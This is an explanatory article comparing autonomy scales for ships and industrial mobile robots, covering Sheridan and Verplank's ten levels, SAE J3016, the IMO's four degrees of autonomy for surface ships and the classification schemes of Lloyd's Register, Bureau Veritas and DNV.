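# Levels of autonomy for ships and industrial mobile robots

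## What levels of autonomy are and what separates them

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that sorts systems by how people and automation divide control between them. Such scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, with mixtures in between. Engineers drew up an early and still influential scale in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The car industry later wrote its own. Shipping organisations and robotics researchers followed, because automation can now steer a ship for part of a voyage and robots carry pallets through warehouses without a driver.

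### Automation and autonomy

It can help to distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous", though many people use the words interchangeably. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) applies the distinction to a ship's autopilot, which holds a set course by moving the rudder, in three situations. (MASS, or maritime autonomous surface ship, is the official shipping term for a ship that can to some degree operate without people.) On open water, when the officer on watch knows that nothing lies ahead for long enough, the autopilot is autonomous because the officer can leave it alone. In waters with obstacles, the same autopilot is only automatic because the officer has to keep judging whether the course is still safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that sounds an alarm early enough for the officer to take over, it is autonomous again until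 the alarm sounds.

The autopilot does exactly the same work in all three cases. The difference lies in whether anyone has to watch it. The international vocabulary for autonomous ships, ISO/TS 23860, draws the line in the same place. Equipment is automatic if it can function without human control under specified conditions; it is autonomous if its makers have also designed and verified it to run that way without human help. (Rødseth and Wennersberg go further and hold that autonomy has no degrees at all.)

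Other fields define autonomy differently. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) defines an automated system as one that runs through a fixed sequence of actions, and an autonomous system as one that works out its own course of action from goals and experience. By that definition, a simple autopilot is automated, not autonomous, in all three situations, with or without radar. The ISO definition is more useful for questions of safety because it depends on whether the officer may safely look away, which an engineer can check.

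A function is a task or group of tasks needed to run the ship or robot. A ship must steer, generate power, stay stable and detect fires, among other things. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that fire protection may have to be autonomous for a whole voyage, while navigation is autonomous only where the anti-collision system can be trusted. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine, whether on board, on site or at a distance. A distant operator works in a remote operations centre, which older papers call a shore control centre, and may supervise several ships, occasionally adjusting a speed or track, or steer one ship directly.

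Every automated system works only in some conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which makers designed a particular system or function, such as daylight, light traffic and moderate wind. The operational envelope is wider and covers the capabilities and limits of the whole ship system, including the people and their work.

"Fallback" means different things for cars and ships. In the car industry, it covers any response to a failure or to leaving the operational design domain, so a driver who takes the wheel when the system asks is performing the fallback. In the ISO vocabulary for ships, a planned handover to an operator is normal operation. A ship enters a fallback state only when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, even with people's help. The risk in that state must be tolerable but need not be minimal. This allowance is sensible because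 a ship that stops its engine drifts and cannot pull over and park as a car can.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Most later scales descend from two ancestors. The older comes from a report for which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person at the surface and a computer could share the work of an underwater vehicle with mechanical arms. Authors today usually cite a condensed version of their list, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces. In paraphrase:

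1. The human takes every decision and action without help.
2. The computer presents all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it.
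10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

Rødseth and Wennersberg place the handover of the final decision from human to computer between levels 6 and 7. Up to level 6, the human can still stop an action beforehand, while from level 7 on, the human learns of it afterwards or not at all. But human control at level 6 depends on the operator paying attention, because the computer goes ahead if the human does nothing, whereas at level 5 nothing happens. If the operator is asleep or distracted at level 6, the computer in practice already makes the decision.

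The list also combines several measures. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, levels 5 and 6 in the form of consent, and levels 7 to 9 in how much the computer tells the human afterwards. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), a later article for air traffic controllers, gives only nine levels, leaving out the one at which the computer decides whether to report.

Critics have objected to using a single scale. A later refinement splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which designers can automate to a different extent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaces the scale with two separate dimensions, the level of automation and the level of human control, both of which can be high at once. This is impossible on Sheridan and Verplank's list, where each increase in automation reduces human control.

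### The six levels of SAE J3016

The other source is a standard for road vehicles, J3016, which SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, issued in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It covers the moment-to-moment work of driving, but not the choice of destination. That work has four parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The table below follows the summary for a maritime audience in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018), but uses SAE's own term for the person on standby at Level 3.

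| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who is the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and automation together | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Automation | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automation | Automation | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
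| 4 | High driving automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Unlimited |

Here too, the steps between levels differ in kind. Up to Level 2, the automation takes over the controls, and at Level 3 it also takes over monitoring. At Level 4, no person needs to be on standby, and at Level 5, the system works without limits on where or when.

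The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for what follows, and the standard's international counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), explains the difference. A Level 3 system that reaches its limits asks the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself whenever necessary. A car that can pull over unaided on only some of the roads within its domain is still Level 3. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) starts from Waymo's cars as its example of Level 4.

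The standard assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The feature's design determines who has which role, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

Brooke and Visnic report in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* that the 2021 revision gave particular attention to the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The committee allows no intermediate levels. Its chair, Barbara Wendling, told the SAE magazine *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021) that "there are no in-betweens" and dismissed labels such as "Level 2-Plus".

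### Criteria that a scale can use

Taken together, the two ancestors and their maritime critics supply seven criteria by which a scale can separate its levels:

- who acts, that is, who works the controls;
- who monitors the machine and its surroundings;
- who takes over when the automation reaches its limits;
- where the people are;
- how fast they must be able to respond;
- which functions the automation covers;
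- how hard the surroundings are.

Response time is the only criterion with a natural unit, which makes its values easy to order. Rødseth and Wennersberg cite driving experiments in which about seven seconds seemed enough for a safe takeover, and they suggest 20 minutes for a ship's crew that has to wake up first. Who acts, who monitors and who takes over can also be ordered, as long as the scale deals with one function at a time. The order then runs from a person doing the job, to a person and a machine sharing it, to the machine doing it alone.

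Functions and surroundings allow only a partial order. A ship that automates navigation and fire detection covers more than one that automates navigation alone. But if one ship automates only its navigation and another only its engine room, neither stands above the other. With surroundings it is much the same. A system that can handle a fjord in any weather outranks one that can handle it only in calm weather, yet there is no obvious ranking between an empty ocean in a gale and a crowded harbour on a still day. Someone would have to settle how many nearby ships equal how much wind. (ALFUS, a framework for unmanned systems, attempts a combined measure of this sort.)

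Where the people are does not show how autonomous a ship is. Rødseth and colleagues distinguish ships whose control positions are always staffed, ships where the crew may leave those positions for a time, and ships with no qualified person on board. They note that each arrangement can go with much automation or little. An empty ship that an operator steers by hand from shore is less automated than a crewed ship that steers itself while everyone on board sleeps. Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that location matters only because it changes the response time. That seems right for taking over the controls, but it is less convincing for a broken pump, which only someone on board can repair.

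A scale with a single row of numbers therefore has to leave out some criteria or combine several. Combining them does little harm for cars, because the driver is usually in the driver's seat and there is essentially one task to automate. On ships, the criteria can vary separately. Rødseth and colleagues observe that the conditions a car must handle are mostly given, while ships range from vessels that trade worldwide to ferries on short sheltered crossings, so the conditions need to be defined for each operation.

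### Four uses of levels

The criteria a scale should keep depend on its purpose. Rødseth and Wennersberg distinguish four purposes. Researchers use levels to compare systems, as with ALFUS. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, used its degrees of autonomy to sort existing rules by how they would apply to ships with more automation. Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them, use levels to set technical requirements. The fourth purpose is to divide responsibility between people and automation, so that it is always clear which is in control.

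Rødseth and Wennersberg care about that last use. *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019) also supports it, proposing to define autonomy by responsibility instead of functionality. Existing scales are weakest for this use. EE World Online's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a criticism from the research literature that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. SAE never claimed that its levels did this, and its summary of the 2014 edition, *Automated Driving*, calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Decades after publishing his own scale, Sheridan was still asking system developers for clear guidelines on authority and responsibility.

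Problems arise when people use a scale for a purpose it was not made for. A regulator who knows that a system is at Level 3 knows that a person must be ready to intervene, but not how many minutes that person has or whether anyone has tested the alarm.

### A reference ship and a reference robot

This section uses two hypothetical machines to compare the scales. The reference ship is a coastal container ship, 120 metres long. For eight hours each night, automation steers it through open water while the crew sleeps on board. An operator in a remote operations centre steers it into port. The reference robot is a pallet carrier in a warehouse. It plans its own route, stops when its laser scanner detects people, and calls a remote operator when something blocks its way.

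On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the ship is at level 7 or higher at night because the automation changes course without asking. The exact level depends on what the system reports to the crew in the morning. Level 6 doesn't apply because nobody is awake to object. On the approach to port, the same ship is at level 1, or at levels 2 to 4 if a computer advises the operator.

SAE wrote its levels for road vehicles, so they apply to ships only by analogy. The port approach is Level 0 if the operator ashore does all the steering and watching, because a remote driver is still a driver. The night passage is at least Level 3, because automation steers and keeps the lookout. It is Level 3 if the ship depends on the crew to take over when something goes wrong, although the crew may need 20 minutes to respond and SAE had seconds in mind. If the ship can reach a fallback state by itself when nobody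 wakes up, it is Level 4. An observer could not tell which level applies by watching an uneventful night.

The robot is easier to classify. It chooses and follows a route without asking for approval, so it is at level 7 or 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, depending on whether it reports each route or only answers queries. By analogy with the SAE levels, it is at Level 4 because it drives, monitors its surroundings and stops by itself, but only within one warehouse. The remote operator does not change the SAE classification, since the robot has already stopped when it calls for help.

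## The International Maritime Organization's four degrees of autonomy

Ships that trade between countries follow treaties that governments negotiate through the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The main safety treaties date from a time when every merchant ship had a crew, and their rules are often based on that assumption. In 2017 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee started a project, called the regulatory scoping exercise, to find out which rules an autonomous ship could not meet and which needed clearer text. The detailed work began in 2018 and ended, for the safety treaties, in May 2021.

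The reviewers needed an agreed list of ship types before they could start, because the same rule may cause no trouble on a crewed ship with good automation but be impossible to follow on one with no crew. IMO (2018) therefore announced preliminary definitions along with the method for the exercise. The final definitions are in circular MSC.1/Circ.1638, which IMO issued with the results in June 2021.

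### The definitions and their cautions

For the exercise, IMO defined a maritime autonomous surface ship as one which, "to a varying degree, can operate independent of human interaction". It then named four degrees:

- **Degree one** is a "ship with automated processes and decision support". Seafarers on board operate and control its systems and functions. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, provided that the seafarers on board are "ready to take control".
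- **Degree two** is a "remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board". Someone controls and operates it from another location, while the seafarers are available to take control and run the systems themselves.
- **Degree three** is a "remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board". Control again comes from another location, but the ship is empty.
- **Degree four** is a "fully autonomous ship". Its operating system "is able to make decisions and determine actions by itself".

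IMO cautioned that the four degrees are not a hierarchy and that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a single voyage.

The degrees do not rank ships by how automated they are, although their numbering suggests a ranking. A ship steered by hand from shore with no one on board is at degree three, but it has less automation than a degree one ship that avoids traffic unsupervised. A degree also describes a ship at a particular time, much as an SAE level describes the feature that a car is using.

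The scale has nevertheless long been used outside the exercise. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, call it a standardised classification that is now widely used. They also describe degree four as a ship without crew on board, which is how many people picture it, but IMO's definition does not mention people.

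### Two criteria in one list

As Rødseth and Wennersberg observe, the four degrees are combinations of how much is automated and where the operators are. The table shows these two criteria separately. "On call" means that people can do something else until the automation alerts them.

| Where the people are | People control the ship | Automation controls it, people on call | Automation needs nobody |
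|---|---|---|---|
| On board | Degree one | Degree one, if they are "ready" | Degree four |
| On board and ashore | Degree two | Not listed | Degree four |
| Ashore only | Degree three | Not listed | Degree four |

The degree four entries all depend on the definition's not specifying whether people are aboard. A ship that needs no human help could still meet the definition while carrying a cook and twelve passengers.

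The missing entry in the bottom row is the more serious one because it describes an arrangement that designers have in mind. Rødseth and Wennersberg use as their model the control room proposed in MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships. Each operator in that control room is responsible for at most six ships and passes complicated incidents to colleagues in a back office. Nobody can steer six ships at once, so the ships must sail themselves most of the time. During those hours they are hardly "controlled and operated from another location", which rules out degree three on a strict reading. They are not fully autonomous either, since they rely on the operator when something unusual happens. A regulator therefore has to interpret one of the two definitions loosely to include them.

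The same difficulty arises with the reference ship at night, when its crew is asleep. Degree one allows unsupervised operation at times, but only with seafarers ready to take control, and IMO did not define "ready". The ship is at degree one if a crew that first has to wake up counts as ready, but not if "ready" means awake and near the bridge. Degrees two and three do not apply because nobody ashore is steering. Degree four, "fully autonomous", describes the steering quite well but overstates the autonomy of the ship as a whole, which still depends on a crew that can be woken.

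On the approach to port, the ship is at degree two because an operator in the remote operations centre steers and the crew on board can take over. Even in this simple case, the label is a little coarse. The definition covers the whole ship, but if the engineers on board are running the engines as usual, only the navigation is under remote control.

Others have dealt with these problems by scoring the criteria separately. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* proposes three: how complex the operation is, how much is automated, and whether operators are present. It divides the last into responsibility on board and responsibility in a remote operations centre. The European Union's maritime safety agency (EMSA, 2020) used one axis for autonomy and another for control in the SAFEMASS study. Its first part examined three types of vessel rated "A3-B1", with small crews and long periods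 when nobody is on the bridge. These vessels resemble the reference ship at night, which has no clear place in IMO's list.

### From rule to verdict

Member states volunteered to review particular treaties or parts of them. In the first step, they went through the provisions and considered, for each degree, which of four statements was true:

- the rule applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating;
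- it applies, does not prevent them from operating, and needs no action;
- it applies and does not prevent them from operating, but may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps;
- it has no application to autonomous ships.

In the second step, they looked for the best way to deal with what they had found. They could rely on an interpretation or on an "equivalence", where a treaty already lets a state accept a different solution that works equally well. They could also amend the treaty, write a new one, or conclude that none of these was necessary.

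Three familiar rules show why the reviewers had to consider each degree separately. They come, in order, from the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW), the collision regulations (COLREG) and the convention on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS). The entries in the table are inferences from the wording of the rules, not the verdicts that the reviewing states recorded.

| Rule | Degree one | Degree two | Degree three | Degree four, nobody on board |
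|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer in charge of the watch must be physically on the bridge or in a room directly linked to it | Possible, but not if the whole crew is asleep | Possible only if an officer stays there while the operator ashore steers | Impossible | Impossible |
| Every vessel must always keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing | Possible with a person on lookout | Possible with a person on lookout; otherwise as at degree three | Depends on whether cameras and microphones count | Depends on whether a computer can keep a lookout |
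| A master who is able to help people in distress at sea must go to them | Possible | Possible | The ship can go, but nobody on board can help survivors | As at degree three, and it is unclear who the master is |

The first rule can be read in two opposite but defensible ways for a degree three ship, because STCW covers seafarers who serve on board ships. One reviewer could report that the rule prevents the ship from operating, because no officer is on the bridge. Another could report that the rule does not apply, because there are no seafarers on board.

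The outcome therefore depended on each reviewer's assumptions, which differed. In its *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1* and related papers (2021), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) told the committee that various states had developed their own assumptions and interpretations of the degrees to complete the work, but had still identified many of the same gaps. That agreement supports the list of gaps more than it supports any single verdict about a particular degree.

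There was less agreement on solutions. According to IACS, the results for each chapter of SOLAS included every option, among them interpretation, a new treaty and no action. IACS advised against amending the chapters one by one, because the changes would be hard to coordinate and could confuse the owners of conventional ships, which will make up most of the world's fleet for a long time. It preferred one new SOLAS chapter with the basic definitions, supported by a separate code with the detailed rules, as already existed for special purpose ships.

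The committee came to a similar view. When the exercise ended, IMO (2021) reported that the best way forward could be a single code for all four degrees. The code would be "goal-based", meaning its requirements would be derived from what a ship must achieve. This approach suits a ship with no bridge better than rules that list the equipment a bridge must have.

Two other IMO committees reviewed their own treaties and found much less to change. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* summarises the results. The Legal Committee, which finished its review in July 2021, concluded that its conventions on matters such as liability and compensation could generally accommodate autonomous ships without major adjustments or a new treaty. The Facilitation Committee, which approved its results in May 2022, reviewed a convention on the formalities of ships' arrival, stay and departure. It found that sections 1, 2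 and 4 need review or interpretation, most of section 3 does not apply to autonomous ships, and sections 5 to 7 can stay as they are.

The difference between the committees probably reflects what their treaties regulate. Moving the helmsman from the ship to an office has little effect on a rule about who pays for an oil spill, but it does affect a rule about who fights a fire.

### Master, crew and remote operator

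Several of the gaps affected so many treaties that the Maritime Safety Committee wanted policy decisions on them before new rules were drafted. The meanings of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" were high on its list, particularly at degrees three and four.

These words matter in maritime law because treaties regularly give duties to the master, who is easy to identify as the person in command on board. On a degree three ship, the nearest equivalent is somebody in a remote operations centre. Rødseth and Wennersberg report fair agreement among lawyers that future interpretations may allow the captain to work there. They see even less doubt that there must be a captain somewhere with some control over the ship. If so, a degree four ship that nobody commands could not sail legally, however good its software. The MUNIN arrangement adds another problem, because one operator with six ships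 would either be master of all six or work for a master who is somewhere else.

The committee also left open whether to designate the remote operator as a seafarer. This matters because the international standards for training, certificates and rest apply to seafarers. If the operator is a seafarer, those standards can serve as a starting point, although they were written for work at sea. If not, the person steering a large ship into port may fall outside them. The committee found that it would also have to set requirements for the remote operations centre, which no safety treaty had covered.

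The remaining gaps were more practical. Safety treaties call for manual operations and for alarms on the bridge. They rely on people to fight fires, stow cargo and do maintenance, and they require information to be kept on board for inspectors. The reviewers also listed watchkeeping and the consequences for search and rescue.

The Legal Committee shared the concern about masters and operators and also asked, among other things, what "fault", "negligence" and "intention" mean when an autonomous system causes harm. If software rather than a helmsman chose the course, it is not obvious whose intention counts. The committee left the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea out of its review because the convention is not an IMO treaty, but autonomous ships will still have to comply with it.

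The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had submitted draft definitions of "automatic" and "autonomous", but IACS declined to support them because it found the distinction unclear. IACS also objected to abbreviating "remote control centre" as RCC, because rescuers already use RCC for "rescue coordination centre" and both centres might be communicating during an emergency.

### Whether the crew's location belongs in the scale

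Rødseth and Wennersberg think the crew's location matters only through its effect on response time. This view is also an objection to IMO's degrees, because moving the crew ashore would change a ship's degree without changing its autonomy.

They think it very likely that an operator in a well-equipped remote operations centre could take over less than a minute after an alert. Crew members on or near the bridge during working hours would need about as long, but a crew that has to wake up would need 20 minutes. A ship with no one on board and an alert operator ashore can therefore get human help much sooner than one whose crew is asleep.

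This is convincing as an account of autonomy, but IMO wanted to know which treaty rules a ship could comply with, and many of those rules assume people on board. An operator who responds in 30 seconds from an office is still not "physically on the bridge" and cannot carry a hose into the engine room, re-lash a container or pull a survivor out of the water. Compliance with such rules depends on whether seafarers are on board, however fast the connection to shore. A scale based only on response time would have put the alert operator ashore and the officer on the bridge in the same class, and the reviewers would have missed the conflicts they were looking for.

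Location was therefore a sensible criterion for the exercise. IMO arguably applied it too loosely, since the exercise reviewed rules about people on board and the definition of degree four does not mention them. But this reasoning does not justify using the degrees for other purposes. An engineer can infer almost nothing from a ship's degree about how reliable its anti-collision system must be, and an operator can infer nothing about how soon to expect an alarm.

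Some shipping declarations now ask for a vessel's "degree of autonomy", according to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Crossley, 2026), guidance for members of the ship insurer West. Owners of conventional ships do not know what to write. Read in isolation, degree one seems to describe their ships, because automated processes and decision support are standard across the world's fleet. Crossley advises them to answer "Not applicable", because the degrees have no mandatory status and IMO did not intend them for classifying conventional ships. The advice is sound, but it rests more on the purpose of IMO's exercise than on the wording of the definitions. A ship that operates independently "to a varying degree" could be almost any ship with an autopilot, since IMO set no lower limit.

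IACS had asked IMO to re-evaluate the degrees before the exercise ended. It wanted IMO to focus on functions and tasks, and to set requirements for each function in which an autonomous system replaces a human or a remote operator replaces someone on board. It also suggested that a definition of autonomy should begin with four phases of any task: becoming aware of the situation, analysing the alternatives, deciding and acting. The definition would then state whether a person or a machine carries out each phase. Critics had already divided Sheridan and Verplank's single scale into essentially the same stages. The industry still uses the ship-wide degrees, but the code that IMO adopted in 2026 is also organised around functions and operations instead, as Shahbakhsh (2026) points out in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*.

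## Autonomy scales of the classification societies

When IACS asked IMO for separate requirements for each function, several of its members already had autonomy scales that partly took this approach. Lloyd's Register in Britain, DNV in Norway and Bureau Veritas in France had all published one by 2019.

A classification society needs autonomy levels because its surveyors have to decide how much evidence to demand before it certifies a ship. When nobody watches a system, its designers have to show that it detects its own faults, has a backup and works in good and bad weather. A higher level should therefore require more documents, more backup equipment and more testing. In practice these requirements follow the level less closely, and at Lloyd's Register they depend more on the consequences of a failure.

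### Lloyd's Register's single ladder

Lloyd's Register published six autonomy levels, AL1 to AL6, in July 2016. According to Maritime Professional's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016), the levels were meant to let designers, builders and owners specify exactly how much autonomy they wanted. At AL6, nobody would need access to the ship during a mission.

Lloyd's Register included the scale again, with a manual level, AL0, in its *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (February 2017). The code covers surface and underwater craft that can operate with no one on board.

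| Level | Who decides and acts | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, manual | The human does everything | |
| AL1, on-board decision support | The human acts, but a tool offers options or influences the choice, using data from on board | A tool gives advice |
| AL2, on- and off-board decision support | As at AL1, but data may also come from outside | The source of the data |
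| AL3, "active" human in the loop | Decisions and actions take place under human supervision | The human no longer takes every action |
| AL4, human on the loop | The system decides and acts autonomously under supervision, and the human can override high-impact decisions | The system goes ahead unless the human steps in |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The system makes and carries out all decisions, with rare supervision | Supervision becomes rare |
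| AL6, fully autonomous | As at AL5, but with no supervision during the mission | Supervision ends |

The steps between levels are uneven. A ship moves from AL1 to AL2 if its routing advice draws on data from shore, even though the officer's job stays the same. The step from AL3 to AL4 depends largely on two terms. A human "in the loop" usually has to take part before the system can act, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Both definitions mention supervision, but only AL4's mentions overriding. The word "rarely", which separates AL5 from its neighbours, could mean once an hour or once a week.

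Lloyd's Register recognises that a complex system may combine parts at different autonomy levels, and that a system at a high level may fall back on one at a lower level. But the form on which owners describe their craft has space for only one autonomy level, although owners enter separate safety and operational ratings for structure, stability, control, electrical systems, navigation, propulsion, fire and auxiliary systems. An owner whose craft navigates at AL5 but relies on a human to fight fires has to choose a single level or explain the difference elsewhere.

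Those separate ratings, called levels of integrity, mostly determine how much scrutiny a system receives. Lloyd's Register bases them on whether a system's failure could hurt people on board or nearby, harm the environment, or leave the craft unable to do its job or recover. The rating is high if the consequence is unacceptable, medium if acceptable with mitigating factors, and low if acceptable without them.

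For a high-integrity system, Lloyd's Register appraises the plans, surveys the installation and requires trials against specified performance criteria. For a low-integrity system, the designer can issue a statement of compliance, and trials under normal working conditions are enough.

The autonomy level has a smaller role. Designers of the control and navigation systems must consider it when they work out how to reach the required integrity, and the craft's feedback about its condition and hazards must suit the autonomy level. For the electrical system, the code lists failure rates, flooding and fire as considerations, but not autonomy.

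Some requirements depend on whether control is remote or autonomous rather than on a numbered level. A remotely controlled craft must alert its operator when it nears the limit of its range, and go into a safe state if it passes that limit. An autonomous control system must react to other vessels, and someone must be able to override it within a time that suits the operation. The override requirement has no exception for AL6, so even an unsupervised craft must allow a human to intervene.

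*Safety of Autonomous Shipping* (James, Chaplow and Palmer, 2022), written by three members of Lloyd's Register's staff, explains the reasoning behind this approach using the example of a small, slow, supervised craft. Its propulsion and steering may not need high-integrity assurance, because it cannot become a hazard and is quick to recover. This argument relies on the craft's size and speed as well as its supervision, but the autonomy level leaves out size and speed. The American society ABS more explicitly combines supervision with the consequences of failure, using both to assign risk levels to operations in its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2022).

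There was little experience with the upper half of the scale in 2022. James and colleagues report that Lloyd's Register had applied the code to craft under 24 metres, most of them remotely controlled or constantly supervised. Most remote control systems had an independent way to stop the craft or take control, so the surveyors could avoid the harder questions about autonomy. They also ruled out machine learning in safety-critical systems at the time, because there was no formal process for verifying it. That would have been a serious obstacle for a craft at AL5 that used machine learning to recognise other vessels on camera.

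They warn that designers often install a second copy of the same hardware and software as a backup, and that both copies can fail for the same reason. A backup protects against such a fault only if it works differently from the first system.

Lloyd's Register's *Digital Ships* still lists the January 2019 procedure for autonomous and remote access ships and notes that an update is under way. The meaning of "AL" also varies between these documents. In the revised ship procedure that Maritime London describes, it stands for "accessibility level", a different scale that runs from AL0 to AL5.

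### Bureau Veritas's two ratings

Bureau Veritas rates automation and human control separately. Its degree of automation describes how much decision-making authority people have passed to the system. Its degree of control describes how closely people attend to the system, and from where. The definitions below come from the October 2019 edition of its guidelines, as summarised in EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020). (DNV, then called DNV GL, wrote that report for EMSA, as groundwork for a risk assessment method.)

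| Degree of automation | What the system does | What the human does | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | Gathers information | Makes all decisions and controls all functions | On board |
| A1, human directed | Also analyses the information and suggests actions | Decides and acts | On board or ashore |
| A2, human delegated | Also decides and prepares to act, but waits for confirmation | Confirms or rejects | On board or ashore |
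| A3, human supervised | Acts without waiting, and always informs the human | Supervises and can always take control | On board or ashore |
| A4, full automation | Acts under defined conditions, and informs the human only in an emergency | Need not supervise, but can always take control | On board or ashore |

The Bureau Veritas levels are easier to tell apart than those of Lloyd's Register. The system takes on analysis at A1 and decisions at A2. At A3 it acts without waiting for permission, and at A4 it also stops reporting routinely. Bureau Veritas wants to reserve the word "autonomous" for A4 and call everything below it automation.

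The degree of control has two parts with four steps each, DC0 to DC3 for direct control on board and RC0 to RC3 for remote control. The steps depend on how present the crew or remote operators are, for example whether they actively monitor the system or are only available to respond to alarms. Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Control* (2024) presents them as a way to describe the gradual transfer of control between the ship and the remote operations centre.

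If every system receives a degree of automation and both degrees of control, there are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 possible ratings. Some contradict the definitions. A3 requires supervision, so a system cannot be A3 if nobody is watching it on board or ashore. Other combinations are dangerous. An A2 collision avoidance system with nobody at the controls will calculate that the ship should turn, but nobody will be there to confirm the turn. A4 with a full watch on the bridge is safe, but saves little work.

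Separate ratings at least make such mismatches visible. On a single scale, "human supervision" is part of the level's definition, so a reader may assume that a human is actually present. But an owner cannot tell from the ratings alone which combinations to avoid. That requires a rule about how quickly people must be able to respond, which is the basis of a later matrix for autonomous ships.

The two ratings also overlap. A0 requires the human to be on board, although location is supposed to belong to the degree of control. A ship that an operator steers by hand from shore, without computer advice, has no more automation than A0 but cannot be rated A0. The nearest alternative, A1, does not fit either, because it describes a system that analyses information and suggests actions.

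Bureau Veritas applies the degrees to each automation system and allows several degrees within one voyage. The documents owners submit must show what people and the system each do for every function. The operational limitations must also set out how responsibility is divided between the crew and the systems on board, between remote operators and their systems, and between the crew and the remote operators. According to Bureau Veritas' *Are we ready for autonomous ships?*, the guidelines also define minimum levels for essential systems and make recommendations on design, performance and reliability.

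Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) still determines autonomy by the same two factors. Bureau Veritas has also added a class notation, an entry that records that a ship meets a particular set of rules. The notation, USV, has been available since 2022 for unmanned vessels below 500 gross register tons, under the rules in Bureau Veritas' *Unmanned Surface Vessels (USV)* (2022). The reference ship does not qualify because it is too large and has a crew.

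### DNV's ratings by function

DNV's 2018 guideline assigned a level to each function instead of to the whole ship. EMSA gives the five levels:

| Level | Who decides and acts | What separates it from the level above it in this table |
|---|---|---|
| M, manually operated | The human | |
| DS, decision supported | The human, with advice from the system | The system gives advice |
| DSE, decision supported with conditional execution | The system acts once the human has acknowledged the action | The system can act |
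| SC, self-controlled | The system acts, and the human can override it | The system no longer waits |
| A, autonomous | The system acts, normally with no possibility for a human to intervene in the function | The override normally disappears |

DNV's top level is stricter than Bureau Veritas's A4, at which a human can always take control, so a system that Bureau Veritas calls fully automated could be only "self-controlled" (SC) at DNV. The terms also differ, as DNV associates "human in the loop" with both SC and DSE, whereas Lloyd's Register would describe a human who can only override the system as "on the loop".

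DNV also divides each function into four parts, much like the phases that IACS proposed: detection, analysis, planning and action. In navigation, for example, cameras might detect a fishing boat, a computer might work out that it is on a collision course, an officer might choose a new heading and the autopilot might turn the ship. For each part, people and machines together must do at least as well as on a conventional ship. The safety target is therefore the same at every level, but how the owner has to show that the ship meets it changes.

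The guideline's current edition is DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021). Rødseth and Wennersberg count five levels for navigation functions in it. It covers four operating concepts:

- a navigational watch on board with advanced decision support;
- a remote navigational watch, with no crew available on board to help with navigation;
- a remote engineering watch, with help from people on board;
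- a remote engineering watch without such help.

None of the four concepts covers a ship that steers itself while nobody watches, so none fits the reference ship's night passage. The ship's port approach is closer to the remote navigational watch, but this ship has a crew who could take over.

In December 2024 DNV announced a family of class notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS), which took effect on 1 January 2025. DNV distinguishes the notations by function, by category and by location of control. The functions are navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Control can be on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains the four categories:

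- **Remote control:** people operate the ship from somewhere else.
- **Decision support:** a system on board analyses the situation and gives advice, and an operator decides whether to follow it.
- **Supervised autonomy:** the system decides and acts without waiting, but tells an operator its intentions in real time. The operator can stop or override it when necessary.
- **Full autonomy:** an operator stops or overrides the system only in exceptional circumstances.

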